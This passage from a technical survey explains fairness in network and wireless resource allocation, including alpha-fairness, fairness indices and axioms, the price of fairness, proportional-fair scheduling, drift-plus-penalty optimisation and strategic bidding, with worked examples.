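The proportionally fair rates in the parking lot, 2 for the long flow and 8 for each short flow, have an average of 6.8. With α = 1, they are as good as a rate of 6.06 for every flow, so the index is 11 per cent. With α = 2, they are only as good as a rate of 5 for every flow, so the index is 26 per cent. The max-min fair allocation gives every flow 5, so someone with an α of 2 would be indifferent between it and the proportionally fair allocation, but would prefer 3.33 for the long flow and 6.67 for each short flow to either.

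Another economist, Arthur Okun, proposed a thought experiment that gives α a more intuitive meaning. Suppose Ana has twice as much money as Ben, and we can carry money from her to him only in a leaky bucket. Someone with an α of 1 would consider the transfer worthwhile if up to half the money leaked out, and someone with an α of 2 would accept a loss of up to three quarters. In the parking lot, giving the long flow one unit takes one unit from each of four short flows, which is equivalent to losing three quarters. With α = 2, transfers to the long flow are therefore worthwhile until each short flow has only twice as much as the long flow.

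### Axioms for measuring fairness

Atkinson's index is one of many measures of how evenly an allocation shares a total. The encyclopedia article *Fairness* (Lan, 2019) compares the allocations (1, 2, 3) and (1, 10, 100). The ratio of the smallest share to the largest is 0.33 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so by this measure the first is 33 times as fair. Jain's index, which is popular among network engineers, is the squared total divided by n times the sum of the squared shares, where n is the number of parties. It is 0.86 for the first allocation and 0.41 for the second, so by this measure the first is only about twice as fair.

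Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010), in *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, tried to bring order to these measures in the way that Nash had for bargaining. They started from five axioms, which we can state roughly as follows, using the names from Lan's later article:

- Continuity: a tiny change in the allocation does not make the measure jump.
- Homogeneity: multiplying everyone's share by the same number does not change the measure.
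- Saturation: when everyone has an equal share, adding one more party makes less and less proportional difference as the number of parties grows.
- Partition: we can calculate the fairness of the whole from the fairness between groups and the fairness within each group, using a suitable kind of average.
- Starvation: an even split between two parties is at least as fair as giving everything to one of them.

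The partition axiom does most of the work, because it lets us build up the measure for any number of parties from the measure for two. If the average in that axiom uses a power function, the measure must have the form

[s₁^(1−β) + s₂^(1−β) + …]^(1/β),

with a minus sign in front if β is greater than 1. Here sᵢ is party i's share of the total and β is a free parameter. Jain's index corresponds to β = −1, apart from a factor of n, and a measure based on entropy appears as β approaches 0.

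The axioms also imply that a transfer from a richer party to a poorer one never lowers the measure, as long as it does not reverse their positions. But they do not determine β, and the choice of β makes a large difference when someone gets nothing. In the parking lot, the allocation with the highest throughput gives the long flow nothing. Its score is 4 for any β below 1, the same as for four flows with equal shares and no fifth flow, and minus infinity for any β above 1. Its Jain's index is still 0.80, compared with 0.89 for proportional fairness.

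Homogeneity also means that these measures ignore waste. If every flow in the parking lot gets 1 and most of the capacity is idle, the score is as high as if every flow gets 5. An objective therefore has to take the total into account as well, and alpha-fairness does so in a particular way. Since each rate is a share multiplied by the total,

sum of xᵢ^(1−α) = (sum of sᵢ^(1−α)) × total^(1−α).

The first factor depends only on how the parties divide the total, and is a power of the fairness measure with β = α. The second factor depends only on the size of the total. With α = 2, a lower product is better. The proportionally fair rates give 34 for the first factor and 1/34 for the second, and equal rates of 5 give 25 and 1/25. Both products are 1, which is the tie we found with Atkinson's index. Lan and colleagues showed that alpha-fairness gives the fairness factor as much weight as possible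 without preferring an allocation that wastes capacity. Someone could reasonably give it less weight, so this is a second choice that the axioms leave open.

People can also reject the axioms. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* (2022) instead requires that adding the same amount to everyone's share leaves the measure unchanged. On that view (1, 2) and (101, 102) are equally unequal, whereas Lan and colleagues' measures treat the second as almost perfectly equal. *The Landscape of Fairness* (2025) uses a different set of five axioms to single out one measure based on entropy, which has no parameter to choose, but people can still disagree about the axioms.

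### The price of fairness

In "The Price of Fairness" (2011), Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis defined this price as the percentage by which the sum of utilities falls when we use a fair rule instead of maximising the sum. One of their motivating examples was air traffic. Delays cost US airlines an estimated $10 billion in the year to September 2008, and researchers had developed schedules that could greatly reduce the total cost. Most of these proposals remained unused, ostensibly because some airlines would have lost out.

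Bertsimas and colleagues assumed that the feasible set of utilities is convex, closed and bounded, and that every party could get the same maximum if it had everything to itself. With n parties, the price is then at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness, and

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

The 2012 paper extends the analysis to every α. For large n, the guaranteed share of the maximum shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(α/(1+α)).

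The parking lot satisfies these assumptions. Here are its losses beside the worst cases, along with those for a much longer row of 99 links with 99 short flows and one long one:

| Rule | Loss with 4 links | Worst case, 5 parties | Loss with 99 links | Worst case, 100 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness | 15% | 30.6% | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| α = 2 | 25% | 36.8% | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| Max-min fairness | 37.5% | 44.4% | 49.5% | 96.1% |

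Simple networks can reach or come close to the worst-case losses. On three links in a row, with one short flow on each and two long flows crossing all three, max-min fairness gives every flow 3.33. The total is 16.7 out of a possible 30, which matches the 44.4 per cent loss in the table. Proportional fairness loses 30 per cent, very close to its bound, on two links with one short flow on each and three long flows crossing both. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) notes that earlier work had confirmed the exact bound for proportional fairness only when the number of parties is a perfect square. An earlier draft, *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024), gives exact bounds for any number of parties.

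The bounds are worse when some parties could get much more than others. If the largest of the parties' maximum possible utilities is four times the smallest, the 2012 paper's bound for five parties under proportional fairness rises from 30.6 to 60.3 per cent. Without convexity, the price of fairness can be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

A rule that gives up little total utility may also do little for the worst-off. In the row of 99 links, proportional fairness reduces throughput by only 1 per cent, but it gives the long flow only 0.1, compared with 5 under max-min fairness. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore also measure how far the smallest utility falls below the highest minimum that any allocation can achieve. For the long flow, this shortfall is 98 per cent under proportional fairness and 82 per cent with α = 2.

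The term "price" is apt only if the sum of utilities is the right measure of efficiency. Bertsimas and colleagues defend the sum partly because managers already use it, and partly because they consider it the only sensible criterion when parties can compensate one another with money. But they mainly study cases where compensation is impossible. If a user values the first megabit more than the tenth, a fall in total throughput need not be a loss of anything users care about. Calculating the price also requires comparing one party's units with another's, which proportional fairness does not. Researchers later used the same measure for bandit problems, where agents learn by trial and error what each option yields.

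### More fairness, more throughput

Setting α = 0 maximizes total throughput. In the parking lot, throughput falls steadily as α rises, but Ao Tang, Jiantao Wang and Steven Low showed in 2006 that this does not hold in every network, and that max-min fairness can carry more traffic than proportional fairness.

An example network has two small links of capacity 10 and two large links of capacity 100. Ben's flow crosses both small links. Ana's flow crosses the first small link and both large links. The second small link and the two large links also each carry one short flow that uses only that link. When every link is full, total throughput is 200 plus Ben's rate.

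Proportional fairness gives Ben 3.5 and Ana 6.5, for a total of 203.5. With α = 2, Ben gets 4.1 and the total is 204.1. Max-min fairness gives them 5 each, and the total is 205. Proportional fairness gives Ben less than Ana because both of his links are crowded, while an extra unit of capacity on the large links adds little to the objective. Moving one unit from Ana to Ben takes one unit from the short flow on the second small link, but it frees one unit on each of the two large links.

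Tang, Wang and Low also found that adding capacity can reduce throughput. Suppose the long flow in the parking lot must first cross an extra link of capacity 1 that no other flow uses. Proportional fairness gives the long flow 1 and each short flow 9, for a total of 37. Doubling the extra link's capacity raises the long flow to 2, cuts each short flow to 8 and lowers the total to 34. An engineer who judged the upgrade by throughput would think it had failed, even though the sum of logarithms, which the network is meant to maximize, has gone up.

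### Users who come and go

So far the number of flows has been fixed. In a real network, users arrive with files to send and leave when they finish, so a rule that serves some users slowly also affects how many are present later. Thomas Bonald and Laurent Massoulié studied this problem in 2001. *On the Connection-Level Stability of Congestion-Controlled Communication Networks* (Lin, Shroff and Srikant, 2008) describes and extends Bonald and Massoulié's result.

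The model groups users into classes by route. Users of each class arrive at random at a steady average rate, with files of random size, and the class's load ρ is the average amount of data arriving per unit of time. A network is stable if the number of users present does not grow without limit. No rule can keep the network stable if the total load on some link exceeds its capacity, but some rules fail even when the load on every link is below its capacity.

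Suppose that in the parking lot each class of short flows has a load of 5 and the long class has a load of 3. Every link then has a total load of 8, below its capacity of 10. If short flows always have priority, each link is busy with them half the time. A long flow can send only when all four links are free of short flows, which happens one sixteenth of the time. The long class gets an average rate of about 0.6, but its data arrives at a rate of 3, so its number of users grows without limit.

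Bonald and Massoulié proved that alpha-fairness avoids this for every α above 0, and that the network is stable as long as each link's load is below its capacity. A class of flows that falls behind gets a larger share until it catches up. For example, under proportional fairness with one short flow on each link, a single long flow gets 2, while twelve long flows get 7.5 in total.

The proof is quite short if we treat the numbers of users as continuous quantities and choose units so that the average file has size 1. Let n be the number of users in a class and Λ the class's total rate, so that n changes at the rate ρ − Λ. Because n users share Λ equally, alpha-fairness chooses the rates that maximise the sum over classes of n^α Λ^(1−α)/(1−α), or of n ln Λ when α = 1. Since every link has spare capacity, it is also feasible to give each class a rate of (1 + ε)ρ for some small ε. The actual rates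 are at least as good as these, and the objective is concave, so moving from these rates towards the actual ones cannot lower the objective at first. In symbols, this means that

Σ (n/ρ)^α (ρ − Λ) ≤ −ε Σ (n/ρ)^α ρ.

The left side is the rate of change of Σ n^(α+1) / ((α+1)ρ^α), which measures the overall backlog of users. The right side is negative whenever anyone is waiting, so the backlog shrinks. The argument fails at α = 0 because n^α is then 1 even for a class with no users, so the comparison includes rates for users who aren't there.

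This proof assumes that all rates jump to their new fair values whenever someone arrives or leaves. Real protocols take time to adjust, and on a busy network the next user may arrive before the rates have settled. Lin and colleagues removed this assumption for α of 1 or more. In their model, links update their prices at regular intervals, as in Low and Lapsley's algorithm, and the network is still stable if the steps are small enough. They were surprised that the steps need not shrink as the load approaches capacity, even though the number of users then grows very large. Their earlier work covered every α above 0 by adding a limit on each class's total rate.

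Lin and colleagues conclude that fairness is "not merely an aesthetic property". The stability result is a strong argument against giving some classes absolute priority, and should appeal even to an engineer who cares only about capacity. But the guarantee is the same for every α above 0, so it gives no reason to prefer one such value to another. A stable network can still be slow, because the theorem guarantees only that the number of users does not grow without limit.

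### Choosing α

*A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) observes that it is often unclear in advance which α suits an application. Researchers usually try several values, calculate a fairness index such as Jain's for each result, and pick one with an acceptable trade-off. This helps show the options, but the index itself depends on a judgement about what is fair. An engineer who considered 0.8 on Jain's index good enough would accept an allocation in the parking lot that gives the long flow nothing.

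Bertsimas and colleagues suggest choosing α from the worst-case bounds, before knowing the details of any particular problem, and then keeping it fixed. For air traffic, this has a political advantage, because if officials chose α afresh for every storm, each airline would argue for the value that favoured it that day. The bounds give the largest share of total utility that a given α could sacrifice, but officials still have to decide how much to give up for fairness.

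Some values of α have specific justifications. α = 1 suits cases where we can't compare one party's units with another's, because it is the only value for which the chosen allocation doesn't depend on those units. α = 2 minimises the total time to transfer one unit for each flow. Following Harsanyi's argument, we could measure α by asking how much risk people would accept with their own income if they might turn out to be anyone. Rawls would reply that a person's attitude to gambles doesn't determine what people owe to one another.

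Moulin's example of radio stations shows why no single value of α could be right everywhere. Five stations have 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 fans, and alpha-fairness gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans raised to the power 1/α. With α = 2, the most popular station gets about 30 per cent of the time, the next gets 26 per cent and the others get 15 per cent each. The numbers of people and the feasible set are the same in all three of Moulin's cases, but his preferred answer corresponds to α = 1 for music, α = infinity for news from home and α = 0 for sinking boats.

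## 2000 to 2010: fairness over time averages

Moulin's radio plays one station at a time, so listeners with different tastes have to take turns. Mobile data users also took turns around 2000. Qualcomm's High Data Rate system, also known as IS-856, sent data to one user per 1.67-millisecond slot, so everyone else's rate in that slot was zero. In every slot, the smallest rate was therefore zero and the sum of the logarithms of the rates was minus infinity, whichever user the base station chose. Max-min fairness and proportional fairness became useful only when engineers applied them to average rates.

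The rate that a user's channel can support also changes from slot to slot. A radio signal reaches a phone along several paths, and the copies reinforce or cancel one another as the phone or its surroundings move. This effect, called fading, was a nuisance for voice calls. But elastic traffic, such as file transfers, tolerates some delay, as Bonald points out in *A Score-Based Opportunistic Scheduler for Fading Radio Channels*. A base station can therefore wait to send a user's data until that user's channel is good.

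Viswanath, Tse and Laroia (2002), in *Opportunistic Beamforming Using Dumb Antennas*, explain how much capacity a base station can gain from variation in its users' channels. When many users' channels vary independently, at least one is usually near its peak, and total capacity is highest if the base station always serves the user with the best channel. If the average signal is as strong as the background noise, a steady channel can carry at most 1 bit per second per hertz of bandwidth, however many users share it. With a standard model of fading, the limit is 0.86 for one user, 1.20 for two and 1.91 for ten.

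Always serving the user with the best channel is fair if everyone's channel is equally good on average, but some users are closer to the base station than others. Suppose Ana is close and Ben is far away. In each slot, Ana's channel supports a rate of 12 or 4, and Ben's supports 3 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. Ana's worst rate is above Ben's best, so she would get every slot and average 8, while Ben would get nothing. If they took turns regardless of their channels, Ana would average 4 and Ben would average 1.

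### The proportional-fair scheduler

Under the rule that Qualcomm adopted, the base station serves the user with the highest ratio rᵢ/θᵢ, where rᵢ is the rate user i could get in the next slot and θᵢ is that user's average rate so far. Kushner and Whiting (2002) credit the rule to David Tse in *Convergence of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms Under General Conditions*.

After each slot, the base station updates every user's average according to

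new θᵢ = old θᵢ + ε(rate received − old θᵢ),

where the rate received is zero for everyone but the user it served. The constant ε is small, and the average covers roughly the last 1/ε slots.

This rule is a gradient step on the sum of logarithms, meaning that each slot goes to the user who increases the sum most, or reduces it least. The slope of ln θ is 1/θ, so serving user k changes the sum by about

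ε(rₖ/θₖ − N),

where N is the number of users. The −N comes from the averages of all N users, each of which shrinks by a fraction ε before the base station adds the new data. Only rₖ/θₖ depends on the choice of user, so the best choice is the user with the highest ratio.

Here are five slots for Ana and Ben with ε = 0.1, starting from averages of 6 and 1:

| Slot | Possible rates (Ana, Ben) | Ratios (Ana, Ben) | Served | New averages (Ana, Ben) |
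|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 1 | 2.00, 1.00 | Ana | 6.60, 0.90 |
| 2 | 12, 3 | 1.82, 3.33 | Ben | 5.94, 1.11 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 0.67, 0.90 | Ben | 5.35, 1.10 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | 0.75, 2.73 | Ben | 4.81, 1.29 |
| 5 | 12, 3 | 2.49, 2.33 | Ana | 5.53, 1.16 |

The possible rates are the same in slots 2 and 5, but Ben gets slot 2 and Ana gets slot 5 because by then her average has fallen and his has risen. In slot 3, both channels are poor and the sum of logarithms falls, but serving Ana would have reduced it further.

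With a small ε, the averages settle near 5 for Ana and 1.25 for Ben. Each gets every slot in which only their own channel is good, and they share the rest equally. Both get 25 per cent more than they would by alternating. Kushner and Whiting give an example with continuous fading, in which two users could average 572 and 128 bits per slot if each had the base station to themselves. Alternation would give them half those rates, and the ratio rule gives them three quarters, or 429 and 96. With ten users, each would get 29 per cent of their own mean rate instead of 10 per cent.

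In these examples each user gets the same number of slots because the channels fluctuate by the same proportion. If Ana's channel were constant and Ben's had the same mean but faded as in Kushner and Whiting's example, Ben would get only 34 per cent of the slots. He would still have a slightly higher average rate than Ana, because he would get his slots when his channel was at its peaks. Bonald, who sees several shortcomings in the ratio rule, proposed ranking each user's current rate against that user's own recent rates and serving the user with the best rank. This gives everyone about the same number of slots.

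### Making channels fluctuate on purpose

The gain from waiting depends on how much channels vary within the time users can wait. Viswanath and colleagues simulated the IS-856 system with the ratio rule and an averaging window of 1.67 seconds, or 1,000 slots. Total throughput rose with the number of users, but rose much more when users walked at 3 kilometres per hour than when they stayed still and only objects around them moved.

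They created artificial fading for stationary users. The base station sends the same signal from two or more antennas while continually changing the balance of power and the relative timing of the waves. For a user whom two antennas reach equally well, the strength of the combined signal swings between zero and twice what a single antenna would provide with the same total power. At the peak, the signals reinforce each other at that user's phone as if the base station had aimed them there. Deliberate aiming would require each phone to measure and report the signal from every antenna separately. With artificial fading, each phone reports only the overall signal quality, and the ratio rule selects a user near a peak. With enough users, the performance approaches that of deliberate aiming.

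In their simulation of stationary users, total throughput rose when two antennas transmitted with equal power and their relative timing went through a full cycle every 30 milliseconds. Faster changes would create more peaks within the window, but phones need time to measure the channel and report back. The antennas are "dumb" in that neither the base station nor the phones need extra signal processing, so an operator can add them without replacing phones.

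### Where the averages settle

If the long-run averages settle, taking the best small step in every slot makes them proportionally fair. The rule always picks the user with the highest rᵢ/θᵢ, so once the averages are steady, no other policy with long-run averages y can achieve a higher Σ yᵢ/θᵢ than the rule's own Σ θᵢ/θᵢ = N. Therefore Σ (yᵢ − θᵢ)/θᵢ ≤ 0, which is Kelly's percentage test.

Kushner and Whiting proved that the averages do settle, at the same values from any starting point. They slightly modified the rule by adding a small constant to each average, which avoids dividing by numbers close to zero. For small ε, the averages closely follow a smooth path on which

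dθᵢ/dt = hᵢ(θ) − θᵢ,

where hᵢ(θ) is the mean rate user i would receive if the averages stayed at θ.

The proof relies on competition between users for service. If everyone else's average rises and Ana's stays the same, their ratios fall, so Ana gets at least as much service as before. As a result, if one path starts with every average at least as high as on another path, its averages stay at least as high. Paths that start near zero rise steadily to a common limit. Every other path starts above one of these, so it cannot end below that limit, and a separate argument using the sum of logarithms shows that it cannot end above it either.

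Stolyar (2005), in *On the Asymptotic Optimality of the Gradient Scheduling Algorithm*, extended the optimality result to concave utility functions of long-run average rates in general, and to systems that can serve several users at once. In the single-user setting, the gradient rule multiplies each user's current rate by the slope of the objective at that user's average. For alpha-fairness, this means serving the user with the highest rᵢ/θᵢ^α. Several rules give Ana and Ben these long-run averages:

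| Rule for each slot | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the highest current rate | 8 | 0 |
| Alternate | 4 | 1 |
| Serve the highest r/θ (α = 1) | 5 | 1.25 |
| Serve the highest r/θ² (α = 2) | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Serve the lowest average | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Best possible for max-min fairness | 1.85 | 1.85 |

The last two rows show a problem with the minimum. A small addition to the lower average raises the minimum and a small addition to the higher average doesn't, so the gradient rule would always serve whoever has the lower average. It would therefore ignore the current channels and waste Ana's good slots. Ana and Ben can each average 1.85 if Ana gets about 62 per cent of the slots in which her rate is 12 and Ben's is 1, and Ben gets all the others. The gradient rule misses this allocation because the minimum has no single slope where the two averages are equal.

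### The drift-plus-penalty method

In the mid-2000s Michael Neely, Eytan Modiano and Chih-Ping Li developed a method that also works for objectives with corners. Neely later presented it for repeated games, where it also enforces constraints on the players' incentives. Without those constraints, the method works as follows.

Let φ be a concave fairness function of the parties' time-average utilities that never falls when one of them rises. φ applies to averages, but the scheduler has to act in each round. The method therefore gives each party i a target γᵢ(t) in every round t, between zero and the most that any party can get in a round. Neely calls these targets auxiliary variables. The new problem is to maximise the average of φ(γ(t)) over all rounds while keeping each party's average target no higher than its average utility.

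By Jensen's inequality, φ of the average targets is at least the average of φ(γ(t)), so a solution to the new problem does at least as well on the original objective. The new problem's maximum is also at least as high as the original's, because the scheduler could set each party's target in every round to that party's long-run average in the original problem's optimal solution. The two problems therefore have the same maximum, φ*. The advantage of the new problem is that each round contributes separately to the objective.

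A virtual queue for each party keeps track of the condition on averages:

Zᵢ(t + 1) = max[Zᵢ(t) + γᵢ(t) − uᵢ(t), 0],

where uᵢ(t) is the party's actual utility in round t. The queue is like a debt that grows when the party gets less than its target and shrinks when it gets more. If the debt grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the condition holds in the long run. Neely's own version lets these queues go negative, so that it also covers objectives that fall when someone gains.

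In each round, the scheduler observes the current conditions and then:

- chooses the targets that maximise Vφ(γ) − Σ Zᵢγᵢ,
- chooses the action that maximises Σ Zᵢuᵢ,
- updates the queues.

V is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The scheduler doesn't need the probabilities of the conditions. On a mobile network, the second step means serving the user with the highest Zᵢrᵢ, so the virtual queue Zᵢ takes the place of 1/θᵢ in the ratio rule.

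The method is closely related to Low and Lapsley's price algorithm. We can think of Zᵢ/V as a price per unit of utility. The target is then the amount a price-taking buyer would demand, and the price rises when demand exceeds supply, with a step size of 1/V.

### Smooth targets and switching targets

When the objective is the sum of ln(1 + γᵢ), each party's target depends only on its own queue. The best target is V/Zᵢ − 1, or the nearest permitted value if this is out of range. With V = 1,000, Ben's queue stays near 533 and his target near 0.875, which is also his average rate. If he misses a slot, his queue grows by 0.875 and his next target drops only to 0.872. Ana's queue stays near 133, and her average rate is 6.5. Ben gets less than under the ratio rule because ln(1 + x) is less steep near zero than ln x.

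Neely's other example is the capped minimum, min(γ₁, …, γ_N, c). Raising one party's target above the others' adds to the cost without increasing the minimum, so all parties should have the same target m, between 0 and c. The quantity to maximise is then

(V − Σ Zᵢ)m,

which is a straight line in m. The best target is therefore c for everyone if the queues add up to less than V, and 0 for everyone if they add up to more.

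Suppose V is 1,300, the cap is 3, and the queues stand at 100 for Ana and 1,199 for Ben. The queues add up to 1,299, which is below V, so both targets are 3. If Ana's possible rate is 12 and Ben's is 3, Ben gets the slot because 1,199 × 3 is greater than 100 × 12. His queue stays at 1,199, and Ana's rises to 103. The sum is now 1,302, which is above V, so both targets switch to 0. If the next rates are 12 for Ana and 1 for Ben, Ana gets the slot even though her target is 0, because 103 × 12 = 1,236 is greater than 1,199. Her queue falls to 91, and both targets return to 3.

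The targets are at the cap in about 62 per cent of slots, so they average 1.85, which is what each user can get. Their sudden switches have little effect on service, because service depends on the queues, and each queue changes by only a few units in a single round. Ben's queue stays about twelve times as long as Ana's. At that ratio she can win a slot only when the rates are 12 and 1, which is how the method comes to give her only those slots. The cap changes the allocation only if it is below 1.85, in which case the objective ignores gains above the cap.

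### Why the gap shrinks as V grows

The proof measures the total debt by L = ½ Σ Zᵢ². If no utility or target exceeds M, squaring the queue equation shows that in each round L rises by at most

B + Σ Zᵢ(γᵢ − uᵢ),

where B is NM²/2 for N parties. The change in L is the "drift". Subtracting Vφ(γ), which is the negative "penalty", gives

drift − Vφ(γ) ≤ B − Vφ(γ) + Σ Zᵢγᵢ − Σ Zᵢuᵢ.

The method's two choices minimize the right-hand side, so it is no larger than it would be under an optimal policy that sets the targets to the best long-run averages u* and chooses actions, possibly at random, whose expected utilities are also u*. Under that policy the terms with Zᵢ cancel on average, leaving B − Vφ*. Only the proof uses this policy, so it doesn't have to be known to run the method.

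So the expected value of drift − Vφ(γ) is at most B − Vφ* in every round. We can add this up over T rounds, starting with empty queues, and divide by VT. Since L is never negative,

average of φ(γ) ≥ φ* − B/V.

By Jensen's inequality, φ of the average targets is also within B/V of the maximum. Doubling V halves this gap.

Increasing V allows longer queues. With the objective ln(1 + γ), the target is zero whenever the queue is V or more, so the queue never exceeds V + M. After T rounds, a party's average utility therefore falls short of its average target by at most (V + M)/T. Reducing this bound to 1/V requires T to be of order V², so an error of size ε takes about 1/ε² rounds.

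For games in general, Neely's first bound on the number of rounds needed to reach an error of ε was of order 1/ε³, or 1/ε² if some policy satisfies every constraint by a positive margin. Neely (2014), in *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization*, obtained 1/ε² without that condition. Ignoring constants, this lowers the bound for an error of 1 per cent from a million rounds to ten thousand.

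In a data network, the target can be the amount of new data a sender passes to the base station, so the queue holds real packets and a larger V means a longer delay. If Ben's queue of 533 units were real, a packet would wait about 610 slots, or one second. The proof also assumes that conditions in one round are independent of those in the previous round, which is unrealistic for a phone whose channel stays poor for a while. Huang and Neely (2010), in *Max-Weight Achieves the Exact [O(1/V), O(V)] Utility-Delay Tradeoff*, showed that the same trade-off holds when current conditions affect the probabilities for the next round.

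### Long spells without service

A user can have a good long-run average and still wait a long time for service. Suppose Ana and Ben both have steady channels with a rate of 10, and each averages 5. Ben's bus then goes behind a building and his rate drops to 1. The ratio of his current rate to his average is now 0.2, while Ana's is 2, so she gets every slot until his average has fallen to a tenth of hers. This takes 1.7 averaging windows. With a window of 1,000 slots, Ben goes without service for 2.8 seconds. Kushner and Whiting's simulations used a window ten times as long, which would make him wait 28 seconds.

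A scheduler that starts with poor estimates of users' average rates can divide slots unequally for a while. In one of Kushner and Whiting's simulations with constant rates, the phone with the strongest signal got every slot at first. It then shared them equally with the second strongest, and later all three phones got a third each. A new user whose average starts at zero takes slots even when its channel is very poor, so Kushner and Whiting recommend starting each new user at an estimate of its eventual average.

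Ordinary fading, if it is fast, causes much shorter waits. When ten users have equal and independent chances in every slot, a given user has about a 1 per cent chance of missing the next 44 slots, which last only 73 milliseconds. Waits long enough to matter come from slow changes, such as Ben's bus ride.

A shorter window limits these waits but leaves less time to wait for a peak. Viswanath and colleagues therefore tie the window to the delay the application can tolerate. A scheduler can also guarantee minimum rates. *Optimal Utility Based Multi-User Throughput Allocation subject to Throughput Constraints* (2005) adds token counters to the gradient rule to keep each user's long-run throughput between a lower and an upper limit, though a user can still fall below the minimum for a while.

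The drift-plus-penalty method gives a guarantee for every stretch of rounds. Because Ben's queue can never exceed V + M, his total utility over any stretch falls short of the total of his targets by at most V + M. With V = 1,000, however, the bound allows a shortfall equal to more than 1,100 slots of service at his average rate. His targets also fall as his queue grows, so the guarantee weakens while he waits. A larger V brings the long-run averages closer to the optimum but allows longer periods of neglect in the meantime.

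To account for long waits, one can apply the fairness function to each block of K rounds and then average the results across blocks. Setting K = 1 gives fairness in each round, and a very large K gives fairness over the whole horizon. The right block length depends on how much waiting harms users. Half a second without data ruins a phone call but hardly matters for a large download, and an average over a day would be of little use to either user.

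### When conditions follow no fixed distribution

Long-run averages also raise a problem if the future doesn't resemble the past. For example, a user who drives out of range may never return. Kushner and Whiting allow the distribution of channel rates to vary from slot to slot, such as in a regular cycle, but they still require the long-run averages to converge.

No scheduler can fully solve this problem. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a rate of 1 for the first half of a day, and then one of them loses the signal for good. If Ben's loss were known in advance, the scheduler could give him the whole first half and Ana the second, so each would average one half. Without that information, the scheduler can do no better than split the first half equally, because if it favours one user, the other may be the one who loses the signal. With an equal split, the user who loses the signal averages a quarter,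 which is half of what was possible with advance knowledge.

In 2010, Neely's work on "universal scheduling" used a less demanding standard for such cases. It compares the method with a scheduler that is given the conditions for only the next K rounds and plans each block of K rounds optimally and separately. Each queue changes by at most M per round, so within a block the terms that cancelled in the earlier proof leave a bounded error. The average of φ(γ) is therefore at least the average of the best block results minus BK/V. This holds for any sequence of conditions, without probabilistic assumptions.

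For Ana and Ben, the highest minimum achievable in a block is one half before the signal disappears and zero afterwards, which averages one quarter over the day. This is also the most that any scheduler without foresight can guarantee. But the standard doesn't count compensating a user in one block for losses in another. A larger K counts more of this compensation, but V then has to grow in proportion to K to keep the same guarantee.

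## 2004 onwards: users who act strategically under a fair rule

The schedulers and rate-control algorithms described so far work as intended only if users report their needs honestly and ignore their own effect on prices. But a user who takes up much of a link can lower the link's price by bidding less, and a user who exaggerates their needs can sometimes get a larger share.

### Users who foresee the price

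On a single link of capacity C, Kelly's scheme gives each user a fraction of the capacity equal to that user's payment, or bid, divided by the sum of all bids. The price μ per unit of rate is therefore the sum of the bids divided by C. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) asked what happens when users know this formula and exploit it.

If a user bids w and the others bid W in total, the user's rate is x = wC/(w + W), and the best bid maximises U(x) − w. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

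U′(x)(1 − x/C) = μ.

A price-taking user would stop buying capacity at U′(x) = μ. The extra factor appears because a higher bid also raises the price of the capacity the user already has. This effect hardly matters to someone with 1 per cent of the link, but someone with half the link bids as if a further unit were worth only half its true value.

In the earlier example with a link of capacity 10, Ana's utility was 4√x and Ben's was 6 ln x, and as price takers they paid 4 and 6 for rates of 4 and 6. If both take into account how their bids affect the price, Ana bids 2.32 and Ben 2.75, and their rates are 4.58 and 5.42. Total utility falls by only 0.3 per cent. The price falls by almost half, so Ana and Ben are both better off after paying, and the operator earns less.

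These bids form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no user can gain by changing only their own bid. Johari and Tsitsiklis credit Hajek and Gopalakrishnan with proving that a link with at least two users has exactly one such equilibrium. The left side of the condition above falls as x rises, so we can treat it as the slope of a modified, strictly concave utility function. The equilibrium rates maximise the sum of these modified utilities. A user who is alone on the link has no best bid, because any positive bid buys the whole link, and so would half that bid.

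### Three quarters of the best total

Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that total utility at the equilibrium is at least three quarters of the maximum. They assumed that every utility function is increasing, concave, smooth, and nonnegative at a rate of zero. Payments don't count as a loss, since they only move money from users to the operator.

In the worst case, a link of capacity 1 is worth 1 per unit to Ana and 1/2 per unit to each of many small users. The best allocation gives Ana the whole link, for a total value of 1. At the equilibrium, each small user has a negligible share and behaves almost like a price taker, so the price is 1/2. If x is Ana's share, her equilibrium condition is 1 − x = 1/2, so she takes half the link. The total value is then 1/2 from Ana plus 1/4 from the small users, or 3/4.

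Ana pays 1/4 for her half of the link, so her net gain is 1/4. To get three quarters, she would have to bid 3/4 and would gain nothing. If capacity were worth v per unit to the small users, Ana would take 1 − v and the total would be 1 − v + v², which is lowest when v is 1/2. The loss is also smaller with fewer rivals. Against a single rival with a value of 1/2, Ana gets two thirds of the link and the total is 0.83.

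Curved utility functions cannot produce a worse result than straight lines. We can replace each user's function with a straight line through zero that has the same slope at the equilibrium rate. The equilibrium stays the same because it depends only on those slopes. Let K be the total utility that the replacement removes at the equilibrium. K isn't negative, because the functions are concave and start at zero or above. Concavity also ensures that the original maximum total utility is at most K plus the straight-line maximum. Removing K from both the equilibrium total and this upper bound can only lower the ratio of the first to the second, so the straight lines do at least as badly as the original functions.

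The logarithm does not satisfy the theorem's assumption about a rate of zero, and a percentage loss has no meaning for logarithmic utilities because their total depends on the unit used to measure rates. If Ana's utility is 2 ln x and Ben's is ln x, their highest possible total is 5.00 when the link's capacity is measured as 10, and −1.91 when the same capacity is measured as 1 in a larger unit. The equilibrium total is 0.04 lower than the highest possible total in both cases. The theorem does cover ln(1 + x).

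It also takes capacity as fixed. Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*, let each link carry more traffic at a higher cost. The loss, now measured in total utility minus cost, can reach about 34 per cent.

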